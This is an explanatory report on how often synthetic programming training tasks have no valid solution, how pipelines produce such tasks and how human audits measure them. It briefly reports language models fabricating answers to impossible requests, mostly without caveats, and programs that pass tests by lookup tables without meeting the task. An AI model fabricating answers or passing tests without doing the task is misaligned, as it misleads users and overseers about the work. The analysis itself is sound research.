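# Unsolvable problems in synthetic code training data: how common they are, how they are detected and what they do to models

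## What it means for a programming task to be solvable

Large language models learn to write programs partly from programming problems like those in contests and job interviews. The supply of problems written by people is finite, and models have already trained on much of it, so developers have language models write new ones, a form of synthetic data. Some of the new problems have no valid solution, for example because the text contradicts itself, leaves out a fact the solver needs, or sets a limit that no program can meet. How common these problems are and how much harm they do depend on what counts as a solution, and the usual definition, a program that passes the tests, is too broad.

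A training task usually has three parts: a statement, tests and a reference solution. The statement describes what the program must do and includes constraints on the possible inputs. The tests are inputs with either expected outputs or a program that checks the output. The reference solution is the program stored with the task as its correct answer. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models for contest programming on tasks in which language models had produced all three parts. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the statements, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the test inputs. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote several candidate solutions per task, and a majority vote among the solutions' outputs determined the expected outputs.

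In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the reference solution when given the statement. In reinforcement learning from tests, the model writes its own programs, and the training system runs them and rewards those that pass. Wu and colleagues used their tasks for both methods and set the reward to the share of tests passed. *CodeMidas* (2026), which describes a method for turning existing codebases into tasks, uses an all-or-nothing reward and keeps the test program out of the solver's reach until grading. Mistakes in the reference solution therefore affect fine-tuning, mistakes in the tests affect reinforcement learning, and a nonsensical statement spoils both.

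### A definition

*Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) gives the cleanest definition, based on a format it introduced called the programming puzzle. A puzzle is a short program f, the verifier, which takes an input x and a proposed answer y and returns true or false within a time limit. A solution is a program g whose output satisfies the verifier, so that f(g(x), x) = True. In one puzzle, x is a 60-digit number, and f returns true if y divides x and lies strictly between 1 and x. Finding such a y takes a good deal of number theory, although checking it takes only one division.

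Schuster and colleagues define a puzzle for one input at a time, while a training task normally covers many. The definition therefore needs widening. A task is solvable if there is a program g such that

f(g(x), x) = True for every permitted input x,

with g staying inside the time and memory limits on each of them.

To solve a task, a single program must work for every permitted input. Take the task "given a composite number, print a divisor other than 1 and the number itself". Every composite number has such a divisor by definition, but that doesn't guarantee that a single program can find one for every input within one second. Schuster and colleagues listed factoring among the open problems in their collection. Solvability also depends on which inputs the statement permits. If "composite" were deleted, the task would have no solution, because a prime has no such divisor.

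Programming contests already use something close to this definition. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models write contest problems. A small program called a validator checks whether an input obeys the constraints, which defines the permitted x. Another, called a checker, determines whether an output is acceptable, as f does. The checker matters when many outputs are correct, as when the task is to print any path through a graph, or a decimal number to within one part in a million. A submission is accepted only if it passes every test within the time and memory limits.

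If f is a program, checking a proposed answer is easy. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) used this in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* to produce a million model-written puzzles with solutions, running each solution in a Python interpreter with a one-second timeout. They chose puzzles over English problem descriptions because they expected many model-written descriptions to make no sense, and they saw no standard measure for identifying the ones that described a precise problem.

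Most synthetic tasks, however, are stated in English. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for example, describes a corpus of contest problems that models generated from computer science papers and a list of 1,000 algorithms. When the statement is in English, f is text that nobody can execute, and there are usually far too many permitted inputs to try, so developers run a finite set of tests instead.

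Current models are only moderately good at turning written specifications into tests. In *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents wrote executable checks for 291 requirements from real Python projects. A faithful check had to reject a program that broke the requirement and accept the programs that met it. No agent managed this on more than 63% of the tasks, mostly because the checks copied incidental details of the reference implementation and so rejected other valid programs. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote whole test suites from long, carefully cleaned specifications. About 96% of the best agent's tests were valid, but its suites left much of the specification unchecked and caught only 55.5% of the faults that the researchers had planted.

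### Passing the tests and meeting the statement

Suppose a task has two tests, which require the input 2 to give 4 and the input 3 to give 9. The intended program squares its input, but as *Automatic Programming* (2024), a survey of the field, points out, a program can also pass by returning 4 if the input is 2 and 9 if the input is 3. For any finite list of input-output pairs, a program can store the pairs and look up the output for each input, provided the list never gives one input two different outputs. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024) states more generally that, with no limit on the complexity of programs, some program fits any given set of examples.

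So a passing program always exists, whatever the problem statement requires, because a lookup table can return the stored output for each test input. The table is hard to write when the solver cannot see the tests, but it still exists. This argument only works if the tests have stored outputs. If a checker faithfully applies the statement to judge the output instead, an impossible task can have tests that no program can pass. For example, in the divisor task with the word "composite" missing, no output passes on the input 7.

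A task can look ordinary and still be unsolvable. One example is "Sort any 12 distinct numbers with at most 24 comparisons," if the program can learn the order of the numbers only by comparing two at a time. Twelve numbers can arrive in 12! = 479,001,600 orders, and each order needs its own rearrangement. A comparison has two possible results, so 24 comparisons yield at most 2^24 = 16,777,216 sequences of results. At least 29 orders must therefore produce the same sequence. The program will rearrange all of those orders in the same way, which is right for only one of them.

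The natural tests for this task feed in twelve numbers and compare the output with the sorted list. Python's built-in sort passes every such test because it sorts any input correctly, without relying on a lookup table. It still violates the statement's limit on comparisons, but the tests can't detect this because the output doesn't show how many comparisons the program made. If it were stored as the reference solution, the task's record would show a solution that passes every test.

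Counting the comparisons during the run would help, but a finite test suite would still not be conclusive. If the suite contains 25 different orders, a program written for those 25 can identify the right one in at most 24 comparisons, because each well-chosen comparison rules out at least one.

The sorting task also shows how small the difference between an impossible problem statement and a possible one can be. The counting argument rules out anything below 29 comparisons but doesn't settle whether 29 is enough. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, recount how an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s showed 29 to be too few, while a method published in 1959 sorts twelve numbers in 30. For 16 numbers, the counting argument leaves 45 open, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth had conjectured that 45 would be enough. Stober and Weiß's own search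 showed that 16 numbers need 46. Until then, nobody knew whether "sort 16 numbers with at most 45 comparisons" was a hard task or an impossible one.

Ordinary tasks also show this gap between tests and statement. One problem in HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, asks for a sorted list of the elements that two lists share. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found that a ChatGPT answer passed all the original tests even though it sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, which discards the order. When they expanded the benchmark to about 80 times as many tests, the scores of nearly all 26 models they evaluated fell.

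Tests can also be too strict. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a bug report about the web framework Django, where a date field crashed on very large years. A fix that stops the crash still fails the test unless it returns the exact string "0-0-0", which the report never mentions. Two language models acting as judges found such tests in 23% of the 500 tasks in one benchmark of real bug fixes and 35% of the 731 in another. The judges' verdicts were reasonably reliable, since 61% of 2,186 previously failed fixes passed once a model had loosened the suspect tests in the first benchmark. These tasks derive from human work, so the rates do not apply to synthetic ones. They also do not apply to contest problems, whose statements fully determine which outputs are correct, as *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) notes.

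### Four conditions

If attempts at a task keep failing, or keep passing when they should fail, the cause may be the task statement, the tests or the solver. Variants of the sorting task illustrate these causes.

| Condition | Example | What would mend it |
|---|---|---|
| No solution exists | Sort any 12 distinct numbers with at most 24 comparisons | Changing the statement, for instance to 30 |
| The statement allows conflicting readings | Sort 12 numbers by size, when some are negative | Stating whether −7 comes before 3 |
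| The tests are wrong | At most 30 comparisons, but one expected output has two numbers in the wrong places | Correcting the tests |
| The task is sound but unsolved | At most 30 comparisons, and every program so far has needed 31 or more | Nothing; it needs a better solver |

An ambiguous statement amounts to two verifiers, f₁ and f₂, one for each reading. There may be a program that satisfies each one but none that satisfies both, and the tests will check for the reading their writer had in mind. Liu and colleagues found statements in popular benchmarks that didn't specify which inputs could occur or how to handle errors, so a capable model could fail by making a reasonable guess.

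Wrong tests often come from a wrong reference solution. Liu and colleagues found that 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions were faulty. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets. A test that took its expected output for that date from this program would fail a correct answer, even though the task itself is sound.

Whether to blame the statement or the tests is partly a matter of convention. The Django test requires more than the bug report specifies, but one could equally blame the report for being incomplete. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up benchmark of repository tasks, labels such cases "unstated test requirement" and fixes some of them by adding the missing detail to the statement. The definition above judges tests against the statement, so the Django task is solvable and its test is wrong.

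Unsolved tasks are the easiest to misjudge. Schuster and colleagues had reference solutions for 386 of their 397 problems. One of their puzzles is to find a cycle that would disprove the Collatz conjecture, which holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1. The puzzle has a solution only if the conjecture is false, and in 2021 nobody knew whether it was. Zhou and colleagues report that about 4.2% of the problems their system generated were solvable, but not by the model that had written them. A developer who discards every problem that the model that wrote it cannot solve loses these solvable problems along with the broken ones.

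### Pass@k, false acceptance and false rejection

The standard measure of success on a set of tasks is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Counting this directly from k attempts gives noisy results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, therefore drew a larger number n of attempts per task, counted the c that passed, and computed the chance that a random choice of k among them includes at least one success:

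pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 10 attempts pass, the task's value for k = 5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 0.67 and is biased. Researchers still use the 2021 estimator, for example in *CodeForge-MA* (2026).

Neither a high nor a low pass@k is good evidence of whether a task is solvable. The impossible sorting task would score close to 1 with its natural tests. Sound problems can also score low. Chen and colleagues show a HumanEval problem that is sound but that their model solved with a probability of only 0.005 per attempt. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would all fail about 61% of the time (0.995^100).

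A check on programs or tasks makes a false acceptance when it passes a faulty one and a false rejection when it discards a sound one. A wrong program that passes the tests is a false acceptance, and so is an impossible task that stays in the training set. The error rates for programs can differ a great deal from those for tasks.

A rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are unsolvable, and a check wrongly accepts 20% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the solvable ones. It keeps 20 unsolvable tasks and 810 solvable ones, so only 2.4% of the tasks it keeps are unsolvable, although its false acceptance rate is 20%.

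Zhou and colleagues measured how often tests accept wrong programs and reject correct ones by running 195,988 human contest submissions, half of them correct, against several public test collections. The tests in one collection, CodeContests, accepted 7.7% of the wrong submissions and rejected 46.3% of the correct ones. The researchers' own tests lowered these rates to 3.7% and 14.1%. They attribute the high rejection rates of existing collections largely to invalid test inputs. A correct program may crash or print something unexpected on an input that the problem statement rules out.

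## How generated problems come to have no solution

A language model can write a fluent problem statement without solving the problem, so whether a solution exists depends largely on what the model started from. Developers have had models start from other tasks, fragments of real code, lists of algorithms and complete working programs. Each starting point rules out some faults but allows others. An ungrounded task is one that a model wrote without basing it on existing code, documentation, a known problem or a working solution.

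### The faults

A statement can rule out every program in several ways. All the examples in this table are constructed.

| Fault | Constructed example | Why no program complies |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | Replace each letter of a text with a single digit, so that the text can always be recovered | There are 26 letters and only 10 digits |
| Impossible time limit | Find the smallest of n unsorted numbers in time proportional to log n | For large n the program must stop before it has read every number, and an unread one may be the smallest |
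| Missing data or files | Print the cost of an order using the prices in prices.csv, with no such file supplied | The prices appear nowhere in the task |
| Invented library or function | Rank a list of words with the function sort_by_entropy from Python's statistics module | The module has no such function |
| Sample that contradicts the text | Count the vowels in a word; for "banana" the sample output is 4 | "Banana" has 3 vowels |

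The vowel task is unsolvable because its sample is part of the statement. If the same pair appeared only in the hidden tests, it would be a wrong test. The invented function makes its task unsolvable only if the statement requires using it. An invented package can also become real later. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which examines how models respond to requests that nobody could satisfy, warns that attackers can register the package names that models make up.

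That work also suggests why a model may not detect a fault in a problem statement it has written. The researchers gave 17 open-weight models requests that named nonexistent packages, asked for impossible algorithms or combined conflicting requirements. The models fabricated an answer to 54% of the requests and correctly refused 31%, and two-thirds of the fabricated answers had no caveat. Larger models did better on impossible algorithms and conflicting requirements, where fabrication fell from 84% for models of at most 7 billion parameters to 32% for those of at least 80 billion. Because the requests were deliberately impossible, these rates measure how often models go along with a fault, not how often they introduce one when writing training tasks.

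Missing information also turns up in problems that people wrote, after software extracts them from their source. A language model checked about 39 million problems from web documents for a mathematics corpus used to train *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a model from the Russian company Yandex. About 29 million remained after the check, which looked for parsing errors, missing questions and references to missing context. For programming, Wu and colleagues had a model write some tasks in the style of the interview site LeetCode, where the solver completes a function instead of reading input and printing output. Some of these tasks lacked a standard description of input and output, and their tests had empty expected outputs. The researchers added a filter for this pattern and also discarded any statement shorter than 200 tokens (very roughly 150 words), because such statements were often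 trivial or incomplete.

### Tasks made from other tasks

Self-Instruct, one of the first methods for generating training tasks, has a model imitate a handful of examples. According to *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the developers of Self-Instruct prompted GPT-3 for pairs of instructions and responses, then trained GPT-3 on those pairs. Code Alpaca, an early application of the method to programming, used ChatGPT, 21 seed tasks and a single prompt template to produce 20,000 instructions.

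The seeds set the format of the new tasks and, to some degree, their subject matter. They don't connect a new task to a working program, so every fault in the table can occur. Wei, Wang and colleagues worried instead that so few seeds would pass on the biases of both the model and the seeds.

Code Evol-Instruct, also from 2023, took Code Alpaca's instructions and had a model make them more complex with the help of five heuristics. Adding a constraint is the typical move. Let S(T) be the set of programs that solve a task T, and S(c) the set of programs that meet a constraint c. Then

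S(T + c) = S(T) ∩ S(c),

so an added constraint can remove solutions but never create one. After a few rounds the set may be empty even though each constraint is harmless alone. Take a constructed example. "Return the distinct values in a list" is solvable, and it stays solvable if a model adds "in the order in which they first appear". If a further round adds "in ascending order", the list 3, 1 must produce both 3, 1 and 1, 3. Lists that are already sorted meet both requirements, so tests made only of sorted lists would miss the contradiction. A reference solution to the original task is no help here, because it need not meet the later constraints.

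*OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) applied both ideas on a far larger scale. Its seeds were 25,443 algorithmic problems from contest and practice sites and 1.43 million instructions that a model had written from Python functions. One operation, modelled on Evol-Instruct, altered a single instruction, and another, modelled on Self-Instruct, generated new instructions from a set of existing ones. A single round produced nearly 9 million instructions.

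Ahmad and colleagues then removed every instruction that contained Python code because they found these much noisier than the rest. They traced most of them to one Evol-Instruct heuristic, which concerns repairing or refactoring code. A repair task can also go wrong if the code in its statement doesn't contain the bug that the text describes. After this filter and the removal of instructions that overlapped with benchmarks, about 5 million instructions remained. The researchers don't report how many of the discarded instructions were unsolvable.

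Their pipeline also shows how problems can gradually lose their grounding in working code. The 1.43 million seed instructions were derived from real functions. The model that wrote them also wrote solutions, but the pipeline kept only the instructions. When a model then altered an instruction, the new problem had no working program to go with it, and another model had to write a solution from scratch.

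Developers still build new tasks from existing ones. Zhou and colleagues' system for writing contest problems starts from an existing problem. One of the methods behind *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives a model two problems with their solutions and asks for a harder problem that combines ideas from both. The two solutions show only that the original problems are solvable, so the pipeline has models write a new solution and new tests for the combined problem.

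### Tasks inspired by code and algorithms

Wei, Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the few seed tasks with a practically unlimited supply of real code. Their method, OSS-Instruct, took 1 to 15 consecutive lines from each of 80,000 open-source files and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a programming problem inspired by them, along with a correct solution. The prompt required each problem to be completely self-contained, including any necessary context or code, in an attempt to prevent missing data.

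How much a seed fragment constrains the generated problem depends on what the fragment contains. One seed consisted of import lines, including one for a package that simulates electric motors, and the model turned it into a task about training an agent to control a motor. That task was at least based on a real library. Another seed was the comment "Set degrees", which the model turned into a class for representing temperatures. A third was a single shell command that ran a script called makeErrorFile.py on a dataset, and the model wrote a task about generating an "error file" from a given dataset. The command doesn't show what an error file contains, so the model had to invent a definition, and the task can only be as precise as that definition.

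The prompt asked for a correct solution, but the pipeline did not run the code to check it. Wei, Wang and colleagues removed duplicates but knowingly kept other noisy items, such as those with incomplete solutions, because they believed a model could still learn something from them. About 75,000 tasks remained.

In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) added a step between the code and the task. They also started with better code, selecting 250,000 Python functions from 5 million with the help of a type checker and filters for poor documentation. A model listed the programming concepts in each function, such as pattern matching or data type conversion. The same model then wrote a task based on those concepts and a randomly chosen difficulty level and category.

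The type checker gives some assurance that the original function is coherent, but little that the task is, because the model writes the task from the list of concepts and the function is not a solution to it. A later step protects the dataset. The model writes several solutions with tests, and the pipeline keeps one that passes. In one experiment with 37,000 seed functions, only 24.1% of randomly chosen responses passed their own tests. A response can fail because of a bad task, a bad program or a bad test, so this figure doesn't show how many tasks were unsolvable.

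To build a larger list of concepts for their 2026 contest tasks, Wu and colleagues had a model extract about 84,000 features from 10,000 existing problems and their solutions, then expanded these to 582,608 with another round of prompting. The features include algorithms, data structures and running times, such as "O(n log n)". Combining features from different programs is risky because a running time that one program achieved may be impossible for another problem. For example, a model could produce the smallest-number task in the table by taking the logarithmic running time of binary search, which needs a sorted list, and requiring it for an unsorted list.

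To guard against such clashes, the pipeline first has a model describe how contest problems typically use each feature. The model then selects a subset of features that fit together and writes a short plan for combining them into one problem. A second prompt then turns the plan into a problem statement. In one example, the model chose Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, the Edmonds-Karp algorithm for maximum flow, a segment tree and dynamic programming on trees, and planned a problem about "dynamic network optimization".

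Wu and colleagues introduced the two steps mainly because models given a single prompt picked fewer features and wrote overly simple problems. Models trained on 32,000 two-step tasks scored 40.1% on the contest benchmark LiveCodeBench, against 34.8% for the same number of one-step tasks. But adding more interacting features probably also makes a conflict between them more likely. At this stage only a language model judges whether the features are compatible, because no program exists yet.

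Some problems in the AliceAI corpus also start from computer science papers, which can give better assurance that a solution exists. A paper may contain an algorithm and a proof that it works, but the proof holds only under the paper's assumptions. For example, if an algorithm is fast on graphs with few edges and the generated statement omits the limit on edges, the time limit may become impossible to meet. For these tasks, a model writes the constraints, the examples and the code for generating and checking tests. The pipeline then runs generated solutions against reference tests, and generated tests against solutions known to be correct. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, this removed broken programs, wrong tests and contradictions between statements and examples. The Yandex team doesn't say how many of each it found.

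### Starting from a working program

Reverse generation turns the order around. A developer takes a program that runs and asks a model to write the instruction that the program answers. This seems to settle the question of solvability, and in one sense it does. Let p be a program that finishes within the limits on every input in some set X. The task "give the same output as p for every x in X" is then solvable, because p solves it. In the notation of the puzzle format, its verifier is

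f_p(y, x) = True exactly when y = p(x).

The solver, however, is given a text that a model wrote about p, rather than f_p itself. That text in effect defines a different verifier, f_s. The guarantee holds for f_s only if f_s(p(x), x) = True for every input that the text permits, and nothing in the procedure enforces this.

A constructed example shows what can happen. Suppose p returns the average of a list of numbers, rounded to two decimal places.

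- The model writes "return the average of the list" and leaves out the rounding. The task is solvable, but for the list 1, 2, 2 a test taken from p expects 1.67 and may reject a program that returns 1.6667.
- The model writes "return the median of the list". This too is solvable, but p is no longer a solution, and tests taken from p will reject correct programs.
- The model writes "return the average of the list in constant time". No program can do this for lists of any length, because the average depends on every number and reading them all takes longer as the list grows.

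The third statement is unsolvable even though it describes a working program. With errors of the first two kinds, the task is still solvable, but its tests, and sometimes its reference solution, belong to a different task.

*Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how often models misdescribe code. The study was about how to choose the best of several candidate programs. Four language models wrote programs for three benchmarks, and each was then asked to describe what its own programs actually do, rather than what their author might have intended. The researchers sampled 400 of these descriptions and compared each with its program.

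| Judgement | Descriptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 281 | 70.3% |
| Partly correct: main behaviour right, an important detail missing or blurred | 96 | 24.0% |
| Incorrect | 23 | 5.8% |

They also judged whether each description was specific enough to tell its program apart from similar ones, and found 84.8% specific, 10.8% somewhat generic and 4.5% too generic. The most common flaw was leaving something out, as in the rounding example.

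So about 30% of the descriptions had something wrong with them, but not all of these errors made the task unsolvable. A description that omits a detail normally still has a solution, often many, and even a completely wrong description may fit some other program. In one example, the benchmark task was to return the product of the first even and first odd number in a list, and a faulty program multiplied its two inputs. The model described this program as "Return the product of two numbers, one even and one odd," which is a solvable task, though easier than the original.

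The figures are a better guide to how often statement and program would disagree if someone used such descriptions as training tasks, though only a rough one. For two of the three benchmarks the prompt asked for a single sentence, which makes omissions likely. The models were also small by current standards, at 7 to 70 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues considered the descriptions good enough for their purpose, which only required descriptions that distinguish one candidate program from another. A training statement has to meet a stricter standard, since a solver who has never seen the program must be able to work out from the statement everything the tests check.

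Descriptions written by people can have the same problem. Wei, Wang and colleagues collected 75,000 functions with their comments from open-source files and trained a model to write each function from its comment. The model's score on Python problems did not improve, and its average score across six other languages fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. They suspected that many comments didn't match their functions, but didn't check this directly.

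Some current pipelines avoid part of the problem by starting from a program that already has tests. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes how to train models that generate tasks. For software repair tasks, the model takes a project whose tests all pass and inserts a bug. An automatic check that needs little compute then confirms that the change applies cleanly and that at least one test now fails. A program that passes every test certainly exists, because undoing the change restores one.

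This is a stronger guarantee than reverse generation, because the tests come from the project and don't depend on a model's description of the code. If the solver also receives a written bug report, the report can still omit something a test requires, as in the Django case. The same work checks its code puzzles less strictly, since they only have to run.

### Comparisons between methods

None of these works counts how many grounded and ungrounded tasks have a solution, so they don't directly test the natural expectation that firmly grounded tasks are solvable more often. They instead compare the scores of models trained on the tasks, and those comparisons don't favour the most closely grounded tasks.

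*SelfCodeAlign* compared three ways of writing tasks by testing the trained models on a version of HumanEval with many more tests. The model solved 59.8% of the problems when its training tasks were written directly from a selected function included in the prompt. It solved 65.2% when the tasks were written from concepts drawn from the selected functions, and 64.0% when the concepts came from random snippets. *SelfCodeAlign* attributes the lowest score to the unfamiliar snippet in the prompt, which distracts the model writing the tasks and lowers their quality.

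Ahmad and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction. They trained one model on 4 million tasks written directly from Python functions and another on 4 million tasks from their full pipeline, which moves further from the code. The first model scored 73.8% on the same benchmark and the second scored 83.2%. However, the first set of tasks was probably less varied, because they used the same 1.43 million functions three times to reach 4 million.

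A trained model's score depends on the variety, difficulty and wording of its training tasks as well as their soundness, so a method that generates more unsolvable tasks could still produce a higher-scoring model. KodCode, a synthetic dataset from 2025, gives more direct evidence of unsolvability by reporting how often generated solutions failed for each source of problems, but a solution can also fail because the problem is hard or its tests are wrong.

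## Measuring solvability by human inspection

A person who works through a task can often tell why a generated solution failed its tests. Nobody can do that for hundreds of thousands of tasks, so researchers inspect a random sample to estimate how common faults are in the rest.

### How an audit works

To measure solvability by inspection, researchers draw a random sample of tasks. Before anyone looks at the tasks, they decide which questions reviewers will answer, such as whether the statement contains everything a solver needs. Reviewers then judge each task, and the researchers report the share that passed, with a confidence interval.

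A standard choice of range is the 95% Wilson interval. If a share p of n sampled tasks passes, the two ends of the interval are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If researchers drew many samples of the same size and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share of tasks that would pass inspection. When 135 of 150 tasks pass, the rate is 90% and the interval runs from 84.2% to 93.8%. The same rate in a sample of 1,000 would give an interval from 88.0% to 91.7%. The size of the whole set hardly affects the interval, as long as the set is much larger than the sample.

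The interval allows for an unlucky draw but not for mistakes by the reviewers. Suppose a share u of the tasks are faulty, and reviewers overlook a share m of the faulty ones and wrongly object to a share a of the sound ones. On average they report a fault rate of

u(1 − m) + (1 − u)a.

If 20% of the tasks are faulty and reviewers miss half of the faulty ones, with no false alarms, they will report that 10% are faulty. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this underestimate.

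### Why reading a task is not enough

A reviewer can establish that a task is solvable by finding a program and checking that it works for every permitted input within the limits. Establishing that a task is unsolvable requires a proof, such as a permitted input with no valid output or a counting argument like the one for sorting 12 numbers. A reviewer who finds neither doesn't know whether the task is solvable. Zhou and colleagues let their expert graders answer "unknown" in such cases and reserved "no" for tasks that provably had no solution.

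*Synthesizing High-Quality Programming Tasks with LLM-based Expert and Student Agents* (Nguyen, Pădurean et al., 2025) used a simpler rule for 250 Python exercises that GPT-4o had written for students. Two experts judged the exercises, and each had to try to write a solution first. If an expert couldn't, the exercise counted as low quality. Otherwise the expert checked whether the tests accepted the solution and covered its corner cases, and whether a student could have solved the exercise from the description. This rule is reasonable for exercises about loops and dictionaries, since an expert will rarely fail to solve a sound one, but it would reject many sound tasks if applied to hard contest problems.

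Contest problems also need reviewers who are hard to find. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), an International Olympiad in Informatics medallist judged model-written explanations of solutions. According to the paper, few people outside elite competitive programming are qualified to do this, and a thorough annotation can take several hours. Reviewing whole tasks is probably no quicker, because the reviewer may have no correct solution to start from.

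Just reading the statement and the stored solution takes much less work, but it misses a lot. Sarsa, Denny and colleagues had Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, write 240 exercises for *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models* (2022). Four researchers practised applying the criteria together, then divided a random 120 of the exercises among themselves, with at least two of them settling any "maybe". They judged 75.0% of the exercises sensible and found that the solution matched the statement in 76.7%. When the researchers ran the code, only 51 (30.9%) of the 165 exercises with both a solution and tests had a solution that passed.

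Many of the failures had mundane causes, often a solution that printed a value when the tests required the function to return it. Other tests required impossible results. One passed the list 1, 2, 3 to a function that picks out even numbers and required it to return 2, 4. A reviewer who compares only the problem statement with the solution will miss that fault.

Mismatches between statement and solution are easy to overlook too. One of the Codex exercises describes a class that counts fish by species, with a method called "catch" that returns how many of a given fish have been caught. The reference solution adds one to the count and returns nothing. The description never mentions adding one, although the sample output depends on it. The exercise is solvable, but the reference solution would fail a test that checks the returned number.

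Reviewers of human-written tasks have had the same difficulty. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, human reviewers removed tasks whose tests might reject valid solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports that a later audit found such tests in most of the remaining tasks that models often fail.

That work therefore counted a test as too strict only if the test rejected an alternative fix that followed the bug report. Two language models looked for test conditions that might reject a correct fix, then wrote the alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. Whether an alternative was a reasonable reading of the report was still a matter of judgement, so two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 suspect conditions could not be determined from the report and the existing code. Among 30 conditions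 that the models had not flagged, one researcher objected to three and the other to one. This comparison group matters because reviewers who objected to almost everything would also have confirmed most of the suspect conditions.

### An audit of synthetic contest tasks

In the most relevant audit of training data, Wu and colleagues drew 150 tasks at random from their fine-tuning set of about 200,000 and answered three yes-or-no questions about each.

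| Criterion | Tasks that met it | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is well defined | 135 | 90.0% | 84% to 94% |
| The reference solution is correct | 131 | 87.3% | 81% to 92% |
| The expected test outputs are correct | 131 | 87.3% | 81% to 92% |

For the whole set, the first interval corresponds to somewhere between 12,000 and 32,000 ill-defined tasks.

The researchers don't report how far the three kinds of fault overlap, so the number of tasks free of all three could be anywhere from 97 of the 150 (65%), if no task had more than one kind, to 131 (87%), if the faults overlapped as much as possible. At least four well-defined tasks had wrong test outputs, since 19 tasks had wrong outputs and only 15 were ill defined.

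The fault described earlier, function-style tasks whose tests expect an empty output, accounted for 94% of the wrong outputs. A program that does nothing would pass such a test. The candidate solutions probably defined the function without printing anything, so the majority vote among them was an empty output.

Counted by task, 94% is about 18 of the 19. Function-style tasks made up roughly 15% of the training set, so a sample of 150 should contain 22 or 23 of them. Wu and colleagues don't break the results down by style, but on these numbers most of the function-style tasks had wrong tests and almost none of the others did. The overall rate of 87.3% therefore describes neither group well. It is also out of date for the final training set, because the researchers added their filter for empty outputs after the audit. Removing those 18 tasks would leave 132 in the sample, one of which had wrong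 outputs.

The 90% figure is harder to interpret because a well-defined task need not be solvable. The instruction to sort any 12 numbers with at most 24 comparisons, for example, is clear but impossible to carry out. Wu and colleagues don't specify who the reviewers were or whether they solved the tasks, which would have been a lot of work. A model that the researchers trained to predict difficulty ratings put about 90% of 1,000 generated tasks at 2400 or 2600 on the scale of the contest site Codeforces. Only about 18% of the human-written problems used to train and check that model had those ratings. If the reviewers mostly read the tasks, they could have caught missing information and vague wording but would easily have missed an impossible time limit.

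The rate also describes tasks that had already passed several filters. Before the audit, the researchers had discarded very short problem statements, along with solutions that were incomplete, excessively long or not valid Python. They had also split each task's tests in two and checked that the best solution on one half also did well on the other.

A further filter discarded the 36.9% of tasks on which GPT-5 passed no tests, but Wu and colleagues don't make clear whether they applied it before drawing the sample. If they did, 631 of every 1,000 tasks remained, and about 568 of those were well defined. The share of well-defined tasks before filtering could then have been from 57%, if every discarded task was ill defined, to 94%, if none was. The audit therefore can't show how often o3-mini, which wrote the task statements, produced an ill-defined task.

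### Other audits and what they count

Checking a sample by hand goes back at least to the 2022 paper *Self-Instruct*. One of the researchers labelled 200 of the 52,445 instructions that GPT-3 had produced, along with one input and output for each. Most of the 200 described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct. Few of the instructions concerned programming.

*CodeBenchGen* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to turn fragments of GitHub code into 1,931 benchmark examples, and had computer science graduate students try to solve 64 of them. The students could search the web but not use AI models, and after each submission they saw the test results and could try again. They solved 34.4% of the examples on the first attempt and 81.3% eventually, with some needing more than five submissions.

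Each of these examples already had a reference solution that passed its tests, because the pipeline had discarded the rest. The study therefore measured whether people could write a passing program from the instructions and test feedback. The 18.7% that remained unsolved may have had poor instructions or been too hard. Some of the solved examples may also have had incomplete instructions, since participants could learn a missing requirement from a failed test. With 64 examples, the 95% interval for the final solve rate is wide, from 70% to 89%.

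In *Unlimited Practice Opportunities*, Jacobs, Jaschke and colleagues (2025) came closest to asking explicitly about solvability. Experts rated 92.5% of 200 generated Python exercises solvable (confidence interval 88% to 95%). A second expert independently rated 30 of the exercises and agreed on 92% of the judgements.

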